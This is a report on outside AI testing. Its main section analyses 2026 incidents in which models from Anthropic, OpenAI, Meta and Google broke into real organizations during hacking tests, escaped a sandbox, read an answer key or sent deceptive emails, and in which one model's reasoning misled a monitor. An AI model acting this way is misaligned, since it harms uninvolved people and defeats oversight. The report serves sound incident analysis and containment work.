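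Casper and colleagues compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Developers could start without waiting for a law. Each new system card could list the significant outside findings about the previous model, what the developer did about each one, and the result when the tester repeated the test. For OpenAI, the first entry could be SecureBio's 66%, with the BioTIER score for GPT-6 Astra beside it.

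## April–September 2026: tests that broke into real systems

In 2026, some hacking tests did direct harm, whereas a bad test usually only misleads people about a model. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organizations while working in a test environment that Irregular had built. Those organizations had not agreed to take part, and at least two did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

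Irregular had set the models capture-the-flag challenges against fictional companies. According to their instructions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no internet access, but the machines they were using were online. A model that strayed from its practice target could reach real companies, and its instructions gave it reason to treat those companies as part of the exercise.

### How the machines came to be online

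Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding. Its prompt ruled out internet access, the machines were part of Irregular's environment, and neither company realised that the prompt and the environment did not match. A person familiar with the matter gave Axios a slightly different explanation, saying that such tests typically did have internet access and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

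If the source is right, Irregular may have set up the machines much as it usually did, and the false statement in the prompt was as much to blame as the open connection. Either alone would have been less dangerous, because a model that knows it is online can at least consider whether a company is real, and a model on a sealed network cannot reach a real company, whatever it believes.

The prompts for Anthropic's models also did not list which systems were off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Irregular made another mistake in one scenario by inventing a company name that matched a real organization's web address.

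The Claude models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public versions, though they still had their safety training.

### What each developer disclosed

Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on July 30. OpenAI (2026) followed on August 4, and Meta on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google confirmed its incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

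| Developer | When it happened | When the public learned | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to about June | July 30, and September 9 for the January incident | Four Claude models broke into real systems in seven runs |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | August 4 | A model broke into a website that shared the fictional target's name, then used credentials it found to operate the site |
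| Meta | Undisclosed | August 5 | A model exploited a security flaw in another company's service |
| Google | May | September 18 | Gemini got into the systems of three companies |

Anthropic has given by far the most detailed account. For its July report, the company searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of those runs, all against the same company. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that in the most aggressive run the model had downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

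Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that check new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that vendor's live database.

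In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it stopped.

Outsiders know much less about the other developers' incidents. Meta promised a report once it had finished investigating (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

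### Who noticed, and who told whom

The discovery began with a different accident. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to check its own records:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review, sees signs that Claude reached the internet, and stops all its hacking tests |
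| July 24 | Anthropic identifies the three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and reaches two of the three affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular has told all the relevant developers, by its own account |

The warning went from Anthropic to Irregular, its supplier, and then to Irregular's other customers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes Irregular as telling all four developers, but Anthropic had found its three incidents before Irregular knew of them. The earliest dated from April, so both companies had missed them for up to three months.

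Each developer then decided for itself when to inform the public. Anthropic published three days after it contacted the affected organizations, and OpenAI published six days after Irregular's call. Google took about seven weeks. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. In the remarks Sabin quotes, Adkins does not explain the delay.

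A developer has good reason to wait a little, because it has to find out what happened and an early announcement could attract other hackers to a victim that has not yet fixed its systems. But Anthropic and OpenAI published within about a week without naming anyone, so these reasons hardly explain a seven-week delay.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the year's incidents only from independent researchers and from announcements by AI companies, hacked companies and government testers. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives voluntary advice on notifying affected parties, government and the public.

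### Irregular's version

On August 7, after three developers had come forward, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. A spokesperson declined to "go into further details" because the investigation was continuing (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues".

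Google was also affected, and Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July. Irregular therefore probably knew the answer when it refused to answer the reporter's question. It may have had no choice, since testers usually work under non-disclosure agreements. If so, the public cannot rely on a tester to reveal how far a fault in its own systems has spread.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, attributed the name clash to "human oversight". The company normally checks that an invented company does not exist, but this time it missed a little-known web address. Irregular said nobody had caught the intrusions because they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and customers typically expected results within 48 to 72 hours.

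The time pressure was probably real, since Anthropic's seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would have left little time to read the transcripts. Automatic monitoring is also difficult because the log of a hacking test is full of attacks the model is supposed to make.

Irregular could have checked whether its machines were online without reading any transcripts. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Testing the connection before each run would have taken little time or money.

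The low rate is not very reassuring either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35% chance of including at least one break-in, and Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a release. The incidents also clustered in a few scenarios, so the risk in those was much higher than average.

Two of Irregular's other statements are hard to reconcile with what the developers have published. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its incidents until about five weeks later. Irregular also traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario. This may be true of the name clash, but Anthropic's first four incidents each happened in a different scenario. A better check on company names would not have prevented the malicious package or the scanning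 of 9,000 targets.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also complained that Irregular gave outsiders nothing they could check, such as dates or the names of the people responsible for the fixes. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought a company selling such tests should have solved the monitoring problem first.

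Irregular made one good point, also reported in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. This supports deliberately giving models limited, supervised access. Irregular's models had access by accident, and, according to Semafor's source, Irregular has since cut it off.

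### Why Anthropic's count rose to four

In its July search, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but they missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs.

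This model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, as did seven more attempts. It also searched more widely, got into another organization's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model had used up its computing budget.

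Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. The number of incidents a developer reports therefore depends partly on how hard it looked. OpenAI, for example, based much of its account on Irregular's investigation. So four incidents at Anthropic and one at OpenAI are poor evidence that Claude behaves worse than GPT.

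### How the models reacted to signs of reality

In each of Anthropic's incidents, the model came across evidence that its targets were real. The four models responded differently, and Google has described a fifth response:

| Model | Did it recognise that the target was real? | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It briefly considered that the machines might have nothing to do with the exercise | Continued until its budget ran out |
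| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, in all four runs | Continued, on the assumption that the real company was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It suspected so early on, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued until its session timed out |
| Unreleased Claude research model | Only late in the run, after first deciding that it was on a replica of the internet | Stopped |
| Gemini | Yes | Stopped |

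Anthropic investigated these reactions by going back to a point in a transcript, changing what the model saw there, and rerunning the model from there many times. Opus 4.7 responded more to whether access was permitted than to whether the company was real. Evidence that the company was a long-established business had almost no effect, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

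Mythos 5 was more worrying. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model a single piece of evidence each, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. Stronger hints made it more likely to acknowledge that people might be harmed, but it kept attacking at about the same rate. It left the real package library alone only when told unmistakably that the site was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated library to use instead in 22% of reruns.

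Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was Anthropic's instruction to touch only the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three steps since reading the instruction. A warning at the start of a run of nearly 2,000 steps might therefore not have been enough.

In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the research model, the newest of the three, was the one that stopped. By September, this looked more like luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had identified a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped.

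Google has said that Gemini stopped, but the published accounts describe no reruns of this kind. Without reruns, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini would usually stop or was lucky too.

Newer Claude models do better in simulated versions of the incidents. In a challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation. The 30% may therefore overstate the danger, but Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded the same thing when it was on the real internet.

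### Two incidents with other causes

News reports often grouped the Irregular incidents with OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and with one at the UK AI Security Institute. All three involved models attacking real targets during tests, but they got access to those targets in different ways:

| | Irregular's environment | Hugging Face | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Irregular and its customers | OpenAI | The institute |
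| Internet access | Open by mistake | Tightly restricted, until the models broke out | Open on purpose |
| Limits given to the models | No list of forbidden systems, in Anthropic's tests | The prompt encouraged complex attacks | A list of permitted networks and some forbidden systems, but no rules for using the internet |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had isolated the models except for a connection that let them install software. The models exploited a series of flaws to get out, then took the answers to their test from Hugging Face's systems. This took much more technical skill than anything done in Irregular's environment, where nobody had blocked access to outside systems.

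The UK institute gave the models it tested internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It identified 19 unsanctioned events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported, and the rest involved another developer's models. Martin describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 inventing online identities, planting malicious code in a real software project and sending deceptive emails to the project's developers.

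The institute's security monitoring detected the activity on July 28, three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Detection was faster than in Irregular's environment, where the incidents went unnoticed for months.

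### A supplier's error or a warning about the models

Constantin argued in September that one misconfigured environment is a supplier-management problem and is little evidence of what the models can do. Irregular thought its main incident revealed nothing notable about any model, because the victim had weak security and most frontier models could have broken in. Anthropic had called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a failure to give the model the right goals and limits.

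There are good reasons for this view. Four developers had trained their models separately, and all of them had the same trouble in the same environment. None of it would have happened if Irregular had disconnected the machines.

Some tests were also broken in ways that pushed the models outside the test environment. The early Opus 4.6 had no way to quit its task. The research model went looking for other targets when its assigned target shut down automatically at 24 hours, and Opus 4.7 had taken more than 1,800 steps without finding the hidden string. When Anthropic reran the research model with permission to abandon a broken task, it did so every time, within four steps of finding its target gone.

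The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying its target as one. In the Hugging Face and UK incidents, which had different causes, models also pursued a test into other people's systems, so Irregular's mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

Anthropic changed its mind for similar reasons. In September it concluded that its models had shown two faults. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic called biased reasoning, and they pursued the task recklessly even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The reversal is more credible because the earlier explanation put less blame on Anthropic's own product.

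Anthropic also found that one of its training decisions had probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake.

The company still thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its experiments only partly support this. It gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing a simulated security boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Customers also set impossible tasks by accident, so the danger probably extended beyond hacking tests, at least with the older model.

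Biased reasoning can also mislead a model's monitors. In the package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When that reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged about half. This supports the argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do.

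The configuration error made the harm possible, and the models' conduct made it worse. Testers should care most about the configuration, because they work with new models whose behavior is still unknown and can't rely on those models to stop. The conduct is the bigger worry for everyone else, because most customers want their agents online, whereas Irregular can disconnect its machines.

### Four developers, one supplier

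One faulty environment affected four of the leading developers because they all used Irregular. Hiring a respected firm that a competitor also used probably seemed safe, and each developer may have assumed that the others had checked Irregular's systems. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could both have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully.

Each developer also saw only its own part of the evidence. Irregular wrote that several models had targeted the real web address that matched its fictional company. In one run, Opus 4.7 found accounts on the victim's site with names like those used in hacking exercises, and Anthropic suspects that other AI models had created them. Several developers' models may therefore have broken into the same small company without any of the developers seeing a pattern.

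This also makes the victims hard to count. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each, but some of these nine probably hit the same organization. Irregular is best placed to give the true number of victims but has not published one.

Dependence on one supplier had some benefits. Irregular could warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and one repair protected every customer. If the developers had used four firms with the same fault, three of them might still not know about it. But when Irregular paused the affected tests and cut off internet access, its customers all lost a source of realistic testing at once.

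A second supplier would reduce that disruption and limit how far one mistake could spread, but it could make its own mistakes. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October, when the small evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break in and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed. Developers that want to avoid such accidents will have to inspect each supplier's environment themselves or pay somebody else to do it.

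Epoch AI published its own account of that episode, so outsiders could compare it with the tester's. The developers have not named the organizations that their models broke into during testing at Irregular, and most of what the public knows about the damage comes from the companies responsible.

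## Protecting models, test material and dangerous findings

Specialist testers handle material that attackers would want. A biosecurity tester may hold a login for an unreleased model that never refuses requests, questions about dangerous pathogens, and transcripts in which the model answers them. After the break-ins from Irregular's environment, testers and developers also had to think harder about protecting people who had no part in the test.

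| What needs protection | Main threat | Usual safeguard | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's unreleased model and secrets | Theft, copying or a stolen login | Vetted staff, logging, access that expires | Mostly the developer, on its own servers |
| The tester's questions | A developer trains on them, or the model finds the answers | Holdout sets, canary strings, a ban on training | The tester, largely through its contract |
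| Hazardous results | A leak or careless publication helps an attacker | Redaction and restricted sharing | The tester, sometimes with outside advice |
| Outsiders | The model attacks real systems | Sealed networks and live monitoring | Whoever runs the test environment, ideally with checks by the developer |

### The developer's model

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for RUSI, draws on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, to identify the risks of giving outsiders access to a developer's models. It rates how much each kind of access increases each risk.

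No kind of access is completely safe. Even with ordinary queries, a thief could collect a huge number of a model's answers and train a copy on them. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind, because an intruder could remove its safety training or plant a backdoor. Old test results are among the least risky things to share overall, but they get a high risk rating for accidental exposure because an attacker could learn from them which weaknesses the developer has already found.

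Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples come from outside specialist testing. In the closest one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another, a contractor left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in an open folder, though apparently no one misused it. Neither case involved a specialist tester, so there is little public evidence that testers leak models. But victims may not notice a theft, or may not disclose it.

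The recommended protections are mostly standard computer security. The developer requires physical security keys and gives each tester only the access it needs for its task. For deeper access, the developer can keep the model in an environment from which nobody can copy files. Both sides screen the people involved, and the developer checks the tester's own security before granting access. In 2025, Anthropic described similar manual checks on users who get models without its weapons filters, covering whether the organization was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and protected information.

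Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for all the contractual ones. This works well when the model and the test both run on the developer's servers, but less well for hacking tests, where the tester may build the network that the model attacks. Their report, published two months before the first Irregular disclosure, also concentrated on theft and mistakes by people and largely set aside models that misbehave on their own.

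Their recommendation that contracts require testers to destroy data afterwards can conflict with safety. Once a tester deletes its transcripts, it can't leak them, but nobody can reread them either. Anthropic found its January incident in August only because the transcripts still existed.

Deleting transcripts can also cause legal trouble. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains that a US organization may have to preserve relevant logs once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Courts reserve the most serious penalties for those who destroy such evidence on purpose. A better contract would require the tester to move transcripts to a secure archive and delete them after a year or two if nothing has gone wrong.

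### The tester's questions

Training a model on a test's questions raises its score without necessarily making it more capable. Training on biological questions might also teach it something dangerous. SecureBio therefore forbids companies to train on any part of its tests. The ban also seems to cover training a model to refuse the questions, which matters for a safeguard test because a model that has memorised the BioTIER prompts may refuse those and still answer similar ones.

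SecureBio has several safeguards besides the ban. One is to put canary strings, which are distinctive marker text, into its tests. If the text turns up on a public website, SecureBio knows the file has leaked. A developer can also search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Canary strings take little effort to add and are useful against accidents, but they do nothing if somebody copies the questions without the marker or rewrites them.

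Holdout sets can reveal when test questions have leaked. SecureBio keeps some tasks that it shares with no outside organization, and it regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. Suppose a model gets 70% on 200 shared questions but only 55% on 100 holdout questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 6 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance and the tester should suspect a leak. A 5-point gap could easily be chance. The two sets must also be equally hard, which the tester can best ensure by dividing the questions at random.

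When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and scoring details and reports only summary statistics. A score of 62% gives the developer less information than a list of the 38 questions out of 100 that its model got wrong.

Testers usually have to send their secret questions to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and a developer that logs its traffic could read them. After one round of testing, the secrecy of a holdout set may depend entirely on the developer's promise not to look. The trial in which Google could not see an evaluator's prompts was an attempt to solve this problem.

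SecureBio believes its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke its contract, and it reserves the right to change or refuse a test if the protections are inadequate. Outsiders cannot check whether the procedures would work without seeing them. The right to refuse is probably the stronger protection, because SecureBio can use it before handing anything over.

Testers also have to hide the answers from the model. In the summer of 2026, the US firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with benchmark software from the UK AI Security Institute. According to ComplexDiscovery, the model downloaded the benchmark's public files from the code-hosting site GitHub and read the answer key. Frontier Security had blocked most of the internet but left GitHub reachable so that the test machine could install software. The model needed no exploit,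 and a tester who looked only at the final score would have thought it very capable. A private answer key or a shorter list of permitted sites would have prevented the problem.

### One dangerous finding, from discovery to publication

Suppose a biosecurity tester has a helpful-only model, and it comes up with a new way to get a dangerous DNA order past a supplier's screening. SecureBio's rules and the RUSI report together cover much, but not all, of what should happen next.

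The tester's scientists will probably be the first to learn of a possibly dangerous finding, because they read the model's answers. They then have to decide whether it is hazardous. SecureBio checks whether the material falls within BioTIER's list of things a model should refuse, consults people in universities, civil society and government, or does both. It withholds hazardous material from its readers.

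The developer has to know about a dangerous ability quickly, since it may be days from a launch. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require testers to report such abilities within a set number of hours, though they do not propose a number. The developer will also need the transcript, because it cannot reproduce or fix the problem from an average score. SecureBio's practice is to give companies only summary statistics, and its published rules do not cover how it would handle this conflict. The obvious solution is for the tester to hand over the transcript and stop using that task, since the developer could train on it.

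Whether government hears about a dangerous finding depends largely on the people involved. SecureBio may consult officials but does not promise to notify them, and the RUSI report's suggested clause covers only disclosure to the developer. Executive Order 14409, which the US president signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. A developer outside the framework could still tell officials, as Anthropic did with Gryphon's findings in 2023.

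The supplier's screening company needs details of the method as much as the developer does, because fixing one model will not stop another from finding the same method. Software researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell the maker of a flawed product and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Hurel and colleagues recommend adapting this to AI testing. SecureBio's rules do not mention notifying screening companies.

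The public should learn what the tester found, but not how to reproduce it. The tester can publish that the model got past the screening, how often it succeeded, which version of the model was tested and how much skill a person would need to exploit the result, while leaving out the DNA sequences and the method.

The developer reviews the report before publication, but under SecureBio's rules it cannot remove bad results. Readers can sometimes check this using the reported averages. For example, a report on 40 tasks might give individual scores for 36 and withhold the other four as too dangerous. If the average is 19% over all 40 tasks and 10% over the 36 published scores, the four withheld tasks must average (40 × 19 − 36 × 10) / 4 = 100%.

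So the redaction covers the worst results without hiding them. A report that gave only the 10% would make the model look much safer than it is. Testers should therefore always include withheld tasks in the overall score and state how many they withheld.

Readers still have to trust that the total is right, unless someone independent has seen the full version. After the July incidents, Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. It held back the other transcripts for the time being, to protect the organizations its models had broken into, but planned to give METR all of them. Few private testers can offer a second reader like that. Arranging one would be expensive for a routine report, but it seems worth the cost when a redaction affects the main conclusion.

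### Containment rules after the summer of 2026

Anthropic halted its hacking tests in July, including outside tests of models before release and, briefly, in-house ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In its July account, Anthropic concluded that test environments, including those its suppliers build, increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models. It planned to monitor test transcripts continuously and check suppliers more rigorously. On August 31, Anthropic described the changes it had made to containment and monitoring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that these include real-time monitoring and hardened sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run). ITPro's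 *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that Anthropic was introducing new rules for third-party testers and had moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

Anthropic also began testing new models on a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag challenge with no permitted solution, to see whether they would look for one elsewhere. It admitted that its earlier pre-release checks had not shown how badly its models could behave in that situation.

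OpenAI's models had broken out of an environment meant to contain them, so the company now runs untrusted code, including code written by its models, in stronger sandboxes. It has also redrawn its network boundaries so that a model cannot reach the internet or OpenAI's internal networks just by taking over one task's machine, as SecurityWeek reported in August.

A second barrier helps a great deal if the two fail independently. If each fails in one run out of 1,000, both will fail in about one run in a million. At that rate, over the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, a single barrier would have failed about 141 times, while both would probably never have failed together. But one mistake can defeat several precautions. In Irregular's environment, the same misunderstanding left the machines online and put a false statement in the prompt.

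The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned clients that treating the summer's incidents as one kind of failure could lead them to the wrong fixes, according to ComplexDiscovery. Matching each failure with a remedy shows why:

| What went wrong | Where | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew the machines were online | Irregular's environment | Testing every connection before a run, and watching the logs live |
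| The models broke through the barrier | OpenAI's internal test | Stronger sandboxes, and boundaries that survive one break-in |
| A permitted connection led to the answers | Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | A shorter list of permitted sites |
| The models had internet access but no rules for using it | UK AI Security Institute | Clear limits in the instructions, with blocks behind them |

Irregular cut off internet access and told reporters that it was strengthening the security of its tests. The public knows less about what other private testers have changed. A developer can require the measures in the table when it hires a tester, but a small firm may struggle to afford round-the-clock monitoring.

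### Cathedral and the limits of permission

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. This tested the company's security rather than a model. Anthropic had not hired Cathedral, but the startup had permission to look for weaknesses because it was taking part in Anthropic's bounty program for security flaws. The two companies could not agree on whether Cathedral had followed the rules.

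The public account comes mostly from The Washington Post, which saw a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic used. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it had affected only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, lists business contacts and some basic user account records among the data the researchers reached. The researchers did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful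 part of the attempt.

Anthropic told the Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The company informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's report.

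Nobody seems to dispute that the flaws were real. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said outside software is a difficult risk for every company, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that no independent party had settled the dispute and that neither side had named the suppliers or the flaws.

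Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral was months old, and breaking into a famous AI company is good advertising for a security firm. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's earlier falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic sells to customers who expect it to keep their data safe. An unnamed US official agreed with Cathedral about the danger and told the Post that Chinese hackers might soon do the same (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

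Whoever is right, the case shows that a general permission to test settles little. Anthropic can let researchers attack its own systems, but it normally has no right to let them attack a supplier's. The employees whose salaries the agents reached had probably not given permission either. A tester can usually prove that unauthorised access is possible by reading one harmless record, but an agent searching a company's files quickly may have read hundreds before a person intervenes. Developers could reduce such disputes by requiring bounty participants to list which systems their agents may touch, stop at the first proof of access and hand over complete logs.

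Model testers should also worry about attackers getting in through the business software that testers and developers use to discuss results. If someone pasted a dangerous biological answer into a Slack channel, it would be only as safe as the least secure program with access to Slack, however well the developer guarded the model that produced it.

### Law, contract and custom

Much of what protects models, questions and findings is private agreement or good practice:

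| Basis | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Law | Not breaking into computers without permission; following export controls; preserving evidence when a lawsuit is likely |
| Contract | Keeping secrets; using the model only for the agreed test and period; reporting incidents; not training on the tester's questions; following bounty rules |
| Custom | Keeping holdout sets; adding canary strings; explaining redactions; warning government about dangerous findings |

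The least obvious legal duties come from export controls. Under US rules, giving certain technical information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in the same American laboratory. A tester that finds a hazardous method may therefore need legal advice before sharing it with a foreign colleague or a partner abroad. SecureBio gets this advice from its lawyers.

European law also requires developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate them for dangerous abilities and test them against attackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under this law. Its separate Preparedness Framework covers voluntary practices that go beyond legal requirements, which OpenAI can revise without outside approval.

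A developer and a tester can turn a custom into a contractual duty by writing it into their agreement, but outsiders seldom see these agreements. ComplexDiscovery found no public information on how Irregular and its customers had divided responsibility for accidents, and no settled legal standard of care for AI testing. The developer and the tester can sue each other under their contract, but a company that a model breaks into during a test has no contract with either of them. It would have to persuade a court that they had been careless, and no court has yet set the standard for judging that.

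## Who pays: grants, contracts and the embedded evaluators of September 2026

Specialist testing takes scarce experts, secure networks and a lot of computing power. Developers can easily afford all of this, but a tester that lives on their money has a reason to keep them happy. Testers have found several other sources of money, and many combine two or three:

| Source of money | Example | Main risk to the results |
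|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR | Donors' views decide which dangers get attention |
| Industry grants | SecureBio's virology test, with support from the Frontier Model Forum | The funders' members make the models |
| Cost recovery | SecureBio, for some of its engagements | The tester comes to rely on the income |
| Commercial contracts | Gray Swan's paid engagements and private contests | A harsh report may cost the firm its next contract |
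| Government contracts | METR's technical help for the European AI Office | Officials' priorities crowd out other questions |
| Venture capital | Irregular | Investors expect fast growth, and developers are the obvious customers |
| Sale to a consultancy | Faculty, now part of Accenture | The new owner has other business with the developer |

### Donors, customers and investors

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. Its contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. But METR uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses, which it would otherwise have to buy.

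In November 2025, METR (2025) told potential donors that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. That is a lot for a charity to raise every year, though it is a small sum for a frontier developer.

SecureBio is also a nonprofit, but it lets some developers cover its costs. No shareholders profit from these payments, though SecureBio would still have salaries to pay if the work stopped.

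Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Funding like this lets a firm build simulated companies and racks of test phones before anyone has ordered a test. But investors will want several times their money back, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, so Irregular has to sell more to each of them or find other kinds of customers.

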